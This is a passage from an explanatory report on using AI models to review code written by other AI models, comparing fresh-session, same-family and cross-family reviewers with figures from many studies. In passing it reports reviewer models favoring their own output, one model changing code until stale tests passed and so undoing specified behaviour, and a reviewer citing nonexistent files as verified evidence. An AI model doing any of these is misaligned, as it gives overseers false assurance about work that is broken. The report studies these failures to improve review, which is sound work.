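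Errors of this kind are common. In 38.5% of first failures in BOBA chains, the new code passed all the tests for the current request but broke something that had worked before. Nearly all the wrong implementations in the review experiment were also first failures, so a similar share may have had this fault. If the reviewers saw only the current specification, they would have had to infer the older requirements from the code.

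Cuadron and Gupta give an example from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. One request added labels that turn a function into a command, and specified that certain labels could do this on their own. The next request asked for labels that programmers could combine, but did not cover labels used alone. GPT-5.6, working in a new conversation, saw in the project history that the labels were only one commit old. It concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and its new version broke labels used alone. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests. A reviewer given only the second request would have lacked the same information as the models that wrote the code.

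Starting without the old conversation also made repairs riskier. When GPT-5.6 was wrongly told to fix correct work, it broke the work 1.4% of the time if it still had the conversation. In a fresh conversation, with one correct submission in ten falsely rejected, it broke a passing test in 7.0% of such rounds. A reviewer that can only report findings can't break code this way, but it could send the author a finding based on the same misunderstanding.

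The evidence is fairly weak that removing the author's influence makes up for the lost context. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, withholding the explanation did not clearly improve discriminability, and Song's fresh reviewers did no better with the original prompt than without it. No experiment covered here compared reviews of the same artifacts with and without access to callers, conventions and earlier specifications.

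A reviewer can see the repository and the specifications of earlier accepted requests, rather than just an isolated function, without seeing the author's plan or claims of success. In the cleo case, the missing rule was in the earlier request, not in the author's conversation about the new one. In BOBA, more than 85% of the first failures that broke existing behaviour affected something from an earlier request in the chain, typically three requests back.

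Repository conventions need more care because some may be wrong. In another BOBA chain, Claude Fable 5 found two failing tests in the project's suite and changed the code until they passed. The tests were out of date, and the change undid behaviour that two earlier requests had specified. A reviewer that treated those tests as the project's convention would have approved the change.

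## Do reviewers from other model families catch different errors?

A reviewer can start in a fresh session, without the author's explanation, and check the work against the specification, but still run on the same model as the author and have the same misconceptions from training. A reviewer from another model family may not share them.

The effect of changing model families is hard to measure. A second model may find additional errors because its mistakes differ from the author's, or because it is a better reviewer. Any second review, even by the first model, also usually finds something the first review missed.

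### Mistakes that a model makes every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same mistake. They recorded a model's most likely answer to each question, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

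Asking the same model again can't expose an error it makes every time. One common error detector samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a warning. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this detector had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where guessing would give 0.5. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, which is closer to a review, gave 0.76 on errors that varied and 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

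A different model often doesn't make the same mistake. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But the Llama model is five times as large, so it may have avoided many of these errors because it knew more.

Tan and colleagues also compared model families at equal size. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A second model then read the same questions and answers, and the researchers combined the score from its probe with the score from Qwen's.

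| Second model | Same series as the author? | Second probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The combination with the Llama model did better by about 0.01 at both sizes. The two 3B models were equally good on their own, so the smaller Llama model's advantage must come from how well its signal complements the author's. Going from 3B to about 70B helped more, adding roughly 0.03.

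These figures come from one author model and one set of questions and have no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 could be chance. Also, a probe reads activations directly, while a reviewer agent has to put what it detects into a written finding.

### A preference for familiar output

A reviewer that uses the same model may also be too ready to accept work that resembles its own. Language models generate text by predicting likely continuations, so a model tends to assign high probability to its own output. The reviewer could then judge work to be correct because the text is probable.

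*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early account of this self-preference. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries also grew.

A model that scores its own summaries higher than other models' summaries might be right, because its own may be better. Researchers can separate preference from quality by using work known to be correct or wrong. If a reviewer accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, better quality can't explain the difference, although its own errors may be harder to spot.

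In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, which had this kind of ground truth, the GPT reviewers favored their own work mostly by applying a lower threshold for accepting it. A reviewer from another family would catch more of the author's errors but could also reject more of the author's correct work.

### Thirty-seven models as solvers and verifiers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of self-review, same-family review and cross-family review. It covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Twenty-one of them, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, were further trained to follow instructions or to reason. The other 16 were base models, without this training.

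The nine benchmarks covered logic problems, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and knowledge of the natural and social sciences. A solver model answered each problem, and a verifier model then received the problem and the answer, reasoned about them, and labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

Lu and colleagues judge each pair by its verifier gain:

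verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's accuracy

They call the first term precision, meaning the share of solutions accepted by the verifier that are correct, whereas precision in the earlier examples was about rejections. The first term is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*), where *s* is the solver's accuracy, *a* is the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts and *f* is the share of wrong solutions it accepts.

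The reviewer described earlier accepted 76 correct artifacts and 8 wrong ones from an author with 80% accuracy. This means 90.5% of the work it accepted was correct, a gain of 10.5 percentage points over the author's 80%. With the harsher instructions, it accepted 60 correct artifacts and 2 wrong ones, which raised the gain to 16.8 points even though d′ barely changed.

Verifier gain is therefore higher for strict reviewers. It suits a system in which the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement in accuracy, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three. But more attempts don't help with a self-consistent error, because the solver will keep producing the same wrong answer.

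Gains were generally largest when a model from another family checked the answers and smallest when a model checked its own. Models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

The comparison doesn't hold the solver constant, however. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, but when it checks other families, many of the solvers are weak and leave more room for improvement. If a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, keeping only the solutions it accepts raises accuracy by 15.5 points for a solver that is right half the time, but by only 4.5 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model's own mistakes are also likely to be on harder problems, where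 wrong answers are more difficult to recognise. These differences could explain part of the advantage of cross-family verification.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were in 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairs. They converted each solution into a vector that represents its content, then averaged the similarity between the two models' vectors over all problems. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. In the cross-family pairs, the gain also fell as similarity rose. The same-family gains were too small to show a clear trend.

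Accuracy could explain some of this too. Two accurate models often write similar solutions because both are right, which leaves few easy errors to catch. But after controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, so similarity probably has some effect of its own.

Reasoning training widened the gap between the gains from self-review and cross-family review. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for the Qwen3 models. The trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Their gain from self-review fell, while their gain from reviewing other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

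One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A further check by the same model may then find few additional errors.

Gains also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku than for questions about facts. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku by applying the rules, but it has to know a fact to check it. Checking the refund function requires both, because a reviewer can calculate the deadline for a given order but has to know which date to count from.

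The four DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further, so a few of the cross-family pairs paired related models. This may have made the advantage of cross-family verification look smaller than it is. All the models were much smaller and older than those that now review code, and none could run tests or open files.

Lu and colleagues didn't test whether several verdicts from the same verifier would help as much as one verdict from another family.

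### Two reviews from one model or from two

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* comes closer to answering this question. It reuses the 30 artifacts, the 150 planted errors and the 360 reviews from *Cross-Context Review*. Those reviews were by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the artifacts. Song added 540 reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of these three models reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it.

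The table leaves out the 14 reviews that failed, for example because of a crash. Reviewers that saw only the artifact were supposed to get the same prompt, whichever model they used.

| Reviewer | What it reads | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
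| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Artifact | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

None of the F1 scores differs significantly from that of the fresh Claude session. GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude, but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing in its own session, which scored 27.1%, so being from a different family did not help a weak reviewer.

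A team that runs two reviews might care more about how many errors they find together. Two fresh Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 and remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.006).

Most of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. In the runs Song used for the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, as many as two Claude reviews. On the 29 artifacts where no review failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This difference of about 4 percentage points isn't statistically significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Running GPT-5.4 twice might therefore have worked nearly as well as combining it with Claude.

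The two models also missed 65 of the same errors and found 35 of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 misses in common. The phi coefficient for their misses is about 0.31, fairly close to the value in the earlier example where two reviewers found the same defects hard.

The overlap between Claude's and GPT-5.4's findings was only slightly lower than between two runs of Claude. It averaged 46.1% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, compared with 52.2% for two fresh Claude reviews. The overlap between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 36.5%, but Flash found fewer errors, which lowers the overlap even if its blind spots are the same as Claude's.

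Song also compared pairs of reviews in public data from another benchmark, ReaLMistake, in which GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus checked 649 wrong and 251 correct responses from the first two models. Adding a Claude review to a model's review of its own responses raised the detection rate by only 0.5 points more than adding a second self-review with a differently worded prompt (interval −1.2 to 2.2, which includes zero). Compared with two self-reviews, the mixed pair found more errors and raised more false alarms on GPT-4's responses, but did less of both on Llama's. This looks more like a difference in how readily the reviewers flag errors than in which errors they can recognize. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two self-reviews differed only in their prompts.

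The type of artifact seems to matter as well. The next table gives the F1 scores of reviewers who saw only the artifact.

| Artifact | Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Technical documents | 24.5% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 25.6% |

The author's model did best on code, but outside models did best on documents, where all six combinations of outside model and prompt scored higher than all four Claude conditions. Song suggests that the author's model may understand its own programming patterns better, while an outside model brings different expectations to a document.

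The result for code is less stable. When GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, its score rose to 37.2% and it found slightly more of the errors in code than Claude did (40.0% compared with 36.7%). Claude's advantage was in precision. Each row covers only ten artifacts, and Song gives no margins of error. This is too little evidence for a rule that the author's model should review code.

A reviewer from another family can also raise its own false alarms. Song classified 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false findings, or 9.4%, as products of the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool associated with the author's model didn't exist. An outside reviewer might similarly reject working code because it doesn't know a recent library. Song identified these cases by keywords and didn't check them by hand.

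The scoring problems described earlier apply here too, and the main comparison uses the run in which most of Claude's fresh reviews were in English, so the scoring may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. GPT-5.4 also ran in a program that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer key, but Song can't rule out that the model had access to it.

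Giving one model different instructions can also make its reviews differ. In a small security audit of two C libraries, Song had three models each review the code as an attacker, a defender and a designer. Findings overlapped by an average of 22.8% when one model played different roles and 15.2% when different models played the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so some of the extra variety could be false alarms.

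### Same-product and cross-product review on GitHub

When an AI reviews agent-written code on GitHub, the reviewer is usually the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) used CodAGE, a public dataset of coding agents' activity, to identify 2,830,284 pull requests that agents wrote between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had an AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of those, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some pull requests receiving both kinds of review.

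Products differ in how often they review their own pull requests. Among pull requests that received an AI review, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own and OpenAI's Codex reviewed about half of its own, while other products reviewed nearly all of those by Claude Code and Cursor.

Different coding products don't always use different model families, however. Some can run models from several developers, so two products may use the same model, and one product may write with one model and review with another. Even models from different companies can make nearly identical errors, as Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data showed.

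The reviewers weren't obviously easier on their own product's work. Three of the four products that both write and review code averaged 58% to 65% more comments per pull request when reviewing their own work. Most of this difference came from a few pull requests with many comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted comments, not errors, so their data can't show whether either kind of review found more bugs, or whether running the same reviewer again would have helped.

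### Who found 154 confirmed defects

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied a software team that had sent its code changes to two to four models at a time. The analysis covers 18 artifacts with 154 confirmed defects, reviewed by eight model versions from five developers. Each model worked separately, then was prompted to check its own report more critically and revise it. Seven of the eight versions found 47% to 64% of the confirmed defects in the artifacts they reviewed, while Gemini 3.1 found 15%.

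Of the 154 defects, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model. This is not strong evidence for using several families, because repeated reviews by one model could produce a similar figure. If two reviewers each independently find half of the defects, two thirds of the defects they find will be found by only one of them. In Song's experiment, two fresh sessions of the same Claude model disagreed on 48% of the errors that either found, compared with 54% for Claude and GPT-5.4.

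The team never ran the same model twice on identical code, so Stone states that the data can't show how much repeated runs vary. The case study shows that a second review is useful, but not that the second reviewer has to come from another model family.

Stone also estimates that one developer's models cover 33.6% of the defects on average and that two developers' models cover 57.1%. These figures overstate the benefit of adding a second developer's models because Stone counts a defect as missed even if the model never reviewed the artifact containing it. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, found 47 of the 100 defects in the artifacts it reviewed, but Stone counts this as 47 of 154. Part of the increase therefore arises because the second developer's models reviewed artifacts that the first developer's models did not.

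At least one model found almost every defect on the confirmed list, so the list leaves out defects that all of them missed. A Claude model also helped to write the list, and Claude was one of the reviewers. For this reason, Stone doesn't rank the models, except to say that Gemini 3.1 was the weakest. Adding models also adds false findings, and Gemini in particular cited nonexistent files as verified evidence.

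Some of the reviews were fresh-session self-reviews, in which one Claude Opus session checked code that another had written. These reviewers missed defects that reviewers from other model families caught, but they also found six confirmed defects that no other reviewer reported, including some that Stone considers the most consequential.

### Each model on the other's code

Having GPT and Claude each review their own code and the other's can partly show whether a reviewer finds more bugs because it is more capable or because it differs from the model that wrote the code. If GPT were just the better reviewer, it would find more bugs than Claude in both sets of code. If each model finds more bugs than the other in the code it didn't write, general ability can't be the whole explanation.

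*Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) describes research by Greptile, which sells AI code review and now offers a feature that sends code to a different model from the one that wrote it. Caridad collected 500 pull requests written with Claude Code and 500 written with Codex, which together had about 1,500 comments on verified bugs. Claude Code's review tool, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex's, running GPT-5.5, then each reviewed all 1,000 pull requests.

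GPT found more of the serious bugs in the Claude pull requests, and Claude found more in the Codex pull requests. The four detection rates were 50.5%, 53.7%, 60.0% and 62.0%, so each model led by at least 2 points on the other's code. The comparison does not measure precision or the false-rejection rate.

Caridad attributes the pattern to the types of bug each model tends to produce. Missing behaviour or wrong data made up 35.1% of the bugs in the Claude pull requests and 24.2% of those in the Codex ones, and GPT found 69.0% of such bugs, compared with 63.3% for Claude. Mistakes about what the code was meant to do were more common in the Codex pull requests, and Claude found 40.4% of these, compared with 33.9% for GPT.

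But these differences are too small to explain the result. If each model found every type of bug at its published rate, regardless of which model wrote the code, the different mix of bugs would give it a lead of only about half a point on the other's code. Something else would have to explain the rest. Perhaps each model overlooks particular bugs of its own within every category.

Some of Caridad's choices could also have affected the figures. GPT-5.5 at first posted only one or two comments per review, compared with seven or eight from Claude, and its detection rate was very low until Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten. It often mentioned bugs in its reasoning that it left out of the review. Caridad identified the verified bugs from votes, the tone of replies and the code's later history, but doesn't say how many of the original comments came from the same model families. Greptile's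 own reviewer usually runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a model might more easily match comments written by a related model.

Caridad ran each tool three times on every pull request but averaged the three detection rates instead of combining the findings. The published figures therefore can't show whether three pooled reviews by the author's own model would have found as many bugs as one review by the other model.

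## Does a reviewer's ability matter more than its difference from the author?

A team can choose a reviewer agent for its ability, expecting a model that solves harder problems to find more errors too. It can also choose a model that makes different mistakes from the author, even if that model is weaker overall. Some models offer both advantages, but the author is often the strongest model available, so any other reviewer would be weaker.

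Suppose the shop's author agent runs on a model that catches 80% of the errors in other models' work but only 40% of its own. A weaker model from another family catches 50% of errors, whichever model made them. A general test of reviewers would rank the author's model higher. But if the author produces 20 wrong artifacts, the weaker model catches 10 of them and the author's model catches 8. The weaker model loses this advantage if its rate falls to 40%. The comparison assumes that both reviewers reject the same share of correct artifacts.

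### One author and three reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small experiment on this choice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems correctly. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them.

Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions. One was Flash-Lite itself, which saw only the problem and the solution, as in a fresh session. The others were gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. A reviewer either accepted a solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised its solution once.

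| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 1.45 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 2.2 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | – | 52% |

Flash-Lite caught the most errors, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. The d′ values calculated from these rates show that gpt-oss-20b, the outsider, was better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, not just more cautious. Each d′ is the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-rejection rate, which gives 1.45 for Flash-Lite (1.05 minus −0.40) and 2.2 for gpt-oss-20b (0.16 minus −2.07). With a d′ of 1.45, Flash-Lite would have caught about 27% of the wrong answers if it had been cautious enough to reject only 2% of the correct ones, roughly half as many as gpt-oss-20b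 caught.

gpt-oss-20b made only one false rejection. If it had made five, its d′ would have been about the same as Flash-Lite's. But the gap in false rejections is unlikely to be due to chance, because Flash-Lite rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and gpt-oss-20b rejected none that Flash-Lite accepted (p = 0.000015).

Final accuracy also depended on how the author responded to rejections. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own work, its 59 rejections led it to fix nine wrong answers and change three correct ones to wrong ones. In one case, the reviewer used a theorem about circles to argue that the correct answer, 17, was too high, and the author changed it to 7. The reviewer also rejected 15 other correct answers, which the author kept. If the author had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. The 28 rejections by gpt-oss-20b led the author to fix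 12 wrong answers and spoil none of the correct ones.

Llama accepted 98 of the 100 solutions, and its two rejections changed nothing, although its reviews doubled the number of tokens per problem. It went through one solution step by step and endorsed its answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. Tanveer describes this as a capability floor, a level of ability below which a reviewer has no effect. But one very weak model can't show where that level is, and Llama's behaviour also depended on the prompt, since it mostly returned empty text when given a longer one.

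### What the olympiad experiment leaves open

Tanveer attributes the differences to the reviewers' capability. But each model family appears only once, so ability and family vary together. Tanveer calls gpt-oss-20b a mid-tier model but gives no score for it on these problems. If it solves more than 52% of them, it was the strongest reviewer in the experiment, and the result doesn't support choosing a weaker reviewer that differs from the author. If it solves fewer, the result suggests that difference from the author can outweigh ability.

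Tanveer first planned to study whether models with different errors work better together. That plan failed because no level of difficulty produced similar error rates in all three models.

The outsider may also have used more tokens on each review. Reviewing and revising with gpt-oss-20b added 2,844 tokens per problem, compared with 1,539 for Flash-Lite, even though gpt-oss-20b triggered fewer than half as many revisions. A team could have used the extra tokens for a second review by Flash-Lite.

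The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. Tanveer shortened the input because gpt-oss-20b kept hitting its provider's usage limit. Even after this change, 16% of its reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this can only have lowered the measured detection rate, but the same is true of the false-rejection rate. Unreadable reviews probably don't explain the whole gap in false rejections, since nearly all 16 would have to have fallen on the 17 correct answers that only Flash-Lite rejected.

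Final accuracy was 64% with the outside reviewer and 58% with the author's own model as reviewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.238). The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that this outside reviewer chose its rejections better, but weak evidence that it led to better final answers.

### When the author is the stronger model

In two other studies, a stronger and a weaker model each reviewed its own work and the other's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 recent programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 91.4% of them alone, and GPT-5.5, which solved 71.6%. The reviewer, which couldn't run any code, read the problem and the draft, then returned either the draft or a corrected program.

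*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents with a benchmark suite called AgentCARD. In the three-role teams, a planner writes a plan, a verifier checks it, and an executor carries it out. The verifier approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, and the planner can revise up to twice. On a set of tasks that require software tools, MiniMax-M2.7 executed every plan. It succeeded 80.4% of the time with unchecked plans by GPT-5.4 and 69.9% of the time with unchecked plans by GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

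The table shows how many percentage points each kind of review added to the final success rate. "Stronger" means better at the author's task when working without a reviewer.

| Author and reviewer | Programs (Xiang and colleagues) | Plans (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker author, stronger outsider | +18.1 | +13.9 |
| Weaker author, same model | +12.9 | +4.6 |
| Stronger author, same model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
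| Stronger author, weaker outsider | −8.6 | −5.1 |

In both studies, a weaker outside reviewer made the stronger author's work worse, while self-review left the success rate unchanged. The program counts help explain why. Claude's drafts included 10 failures, and Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of them, so being a different model didn't help GPT-5.5 fix more. But GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the 106 working programs, while Claude broke only three.

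A stronger author also leaves less for a reviewer to fix. A reviewer that repairs 30% of failures and breaks 12% of working programs increases the number of working programs only if the author fails on more than about 29% of tasks, and Claude failed on about 9%.

These figures measure more than the ability to find errors, because the reviewer also wrote the final version of each program. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Both cross-model results fall between the two models' solo scores, as one would expect if reviewers sometimes substituted their own solutions. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting that had prevented the grader from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is needed before it writes anything, but they didn't test this.

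Caridad's study for Greptile used the same two models and found that each caught more bugs in the other's code. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A reviewer that uses a different model from the author may catch more of the author's bugs and still do harm if it also rewrites working code, and Caridad didn't measure false alarms.

A team with access to the stronger model should consider having it write the work. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the contest problems at $0.23 each. GPT-5.5 drafting with Claude reviewing solved 89.7% at $0.44 each.

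The results for plans make a somewhat better case for mixing models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth using only if it could plan better than the planner, but GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans. GLM-5.1's plans led to success 83.8% of the time when GPT-5.4 checked them, compared with 80.4% when GPT-5.4 both wrote and checked the plans. The mixed team also cost less, $0.039 per task instead of $0.070. This suggests that using a different model can help once the reviewer is capable enough, although a gain of 3.4 points on one set of tasks is limited evidence. The verifier also checked plans before anyone acted on them, which differs from reviewing finished work.

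### Ability within a family and across families

A cleaner test would compare stronger and weaker reviewers from one family, and reviewers of similar ability from several families. The study by Cuadron and Gupta allows a rough version of both comparisons, because its ten reviewer models had also attempted the 280 chains of requests as authors. The next table shows each model's success as an author and its Youden's J as a reviewer. J is the share of wrong implementations rejected plus the share of correct ones accepted, minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect reviewer would score 1.

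| Model | Chains completed as author | J as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | −0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.2% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 0.03 |

Among the four Claude models, the better authors were also the better reviewers. This wasn't true of the three GPT models, where GPT-5.6 was the weakest author but the best reviewer. Five models from three families completed between 50% and 54% of the chains, and all five had a J close to zero, but the two GPT models among them rejected work far more often. Among models of similar ability, then, the reviewer's family affected how often it rejected work much more than how well it judged the work.

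Claude Opus 5.5 shows the weakness assumed in the refund shop's example. It accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models', so it caught at most 9% of its own errors and about a quarter of theirs. But a weaker outsider wouldn't easily have done better. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 caught no more than 8% of wrong implementations on average, so they would probably do worse than self-review. GPT-6 Astra caught far more but rejected 58% of correct work. Claude Opus 5, an older model from the same family as Opus 5.5, caught up to 12% of other models' errors and might have been slightly better than self-review. But these are averages over many author models, and Opus 5.5's errors may be harder to spot than most.

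Song's experiment with planted errors also suggests that ability matters. Within the Gemini family, the larger Pro model had an F1 score 2 to 3 points higher than Flash, though Song didn't test that difference for significance. GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points higher than Flash when both saw the original request. The p-value is 0.020 before correction for multiple tests, or 0.071 if failed reviews count as reviews that found nothing. GPT-5.4 and Flash come from different developers, so the gap may again reflect family as well as ability.

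### Weak reviewers

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), models that solved more problems were generally better at judging answers, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problem. Fifteen models answered more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each then judged a sample of answers from all 15. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's problem-solving ability. On easy problems that ability made little difference, and on hard ones a threshold limited its benefit.

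Judges also missed more errors when the author was a stronger model, perhaps because weak models make more obvious mistakes. A reviewer's detection rate on weak models' work is therefore a poor guide to how well it will check a strong model's work. Judges were more likely to accept correct answers when the problems were easy, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong answers.

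Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, could replace GPT-4o as the judge without much loss in some settings with a strong author or with very easy or very hard problems. This was possible because neither judge improved the results much. When a cheap reviewer matches an expensive one, both may therefore be nearly useless for that author.

A good judge can also make up for a weaker author. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one shrank by about three quarters. The experiment didn't compare judges from the author's model family with judges from outside it, so it shows the value of ability but not how much a judge's difference from the author would add.

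### Stronger models and shared failures

Choosing between a more able reviewer and a more different one may become harder as models improve. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a strong outside reviewer may miss much of what a strong author missed. A weaker outside reviewer's errors will look less similar to the author's, but partly because it fails on many tasks that the author gets right, which doesn't help it catch the author's mistakes.

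Suppose an author fails on 10 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer misses an error exactly when it would have failed on that task itself. A strong outside reviewer also fails on 10 tasks, including six of the author's 10, so it catches four errors. A weaker outside reviewer that fails on 40 tasks is the better choice if its failures are unrelated to the author's, because it will catch about six errors, but it catches none if its 40 failures include all 10 of the author's.

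The chains in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark look more like the last case. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, each group would have averaged less than one chain. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that stronger models complete more of the requests rather than different ones. This is evidence about writing code, and a reviewer can sometimes find a fault in code it couldn't have written correctly. But it suggests that a weaker outsider may be little help on tasks where a strong author fails.

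## Do instructions to attack the work find more errors?

A team that keeps the same model can still change the reviewer's instructions. Many review prompts tell the model to assume the work is broken, argue against it or think like an attacker, in the hope that it won't simply agree with the author. But such a prompt may only make the reviewer reject more work, good and bad alike, much as Jin and Chen's more elaborate prompts led models to reject more correct code.

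### Four instructions and their targets

"Adversarial review" can mean at least four different instructions, and one of them isn't aimed at the artifact at all.

| Instruction | Target | Example for the refund function |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults | The artifact | "Find an order for which this function gives the wrong answer" |
| Argue the opposite case | The artifact, or the decision to accept it | "Make the best case against releasing this function" |
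| Refute each finding | Another reviewer's findings | "Show that the reported date error isn't a real bug" |
| Review from an assigned viewpoint | The artifact | "Read this as the employee who handles refund complaints" |

An instruction to find faults can make a reviewer stricter, and it can also make the reviewer better at telling correct work from wrong work (discriminability). "Be extremely critical" tells the reviewer to reject on weaker evidence, which moves the acceptance threshold. "Find an order for which this gives the wrong answer" also gives the reviewer a specific kind of test to try. Testing an order that arrives nine days after purchase, for example, can raise discriminability because a correct function and a wrong one give different results.

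Asking the reviewer to argue the opposite case is riskier, because a language model can argue fluently against almost anything. If its attacks on correct functions are as convincing as its attacks on faulty ones, they don't help tell the two apart.

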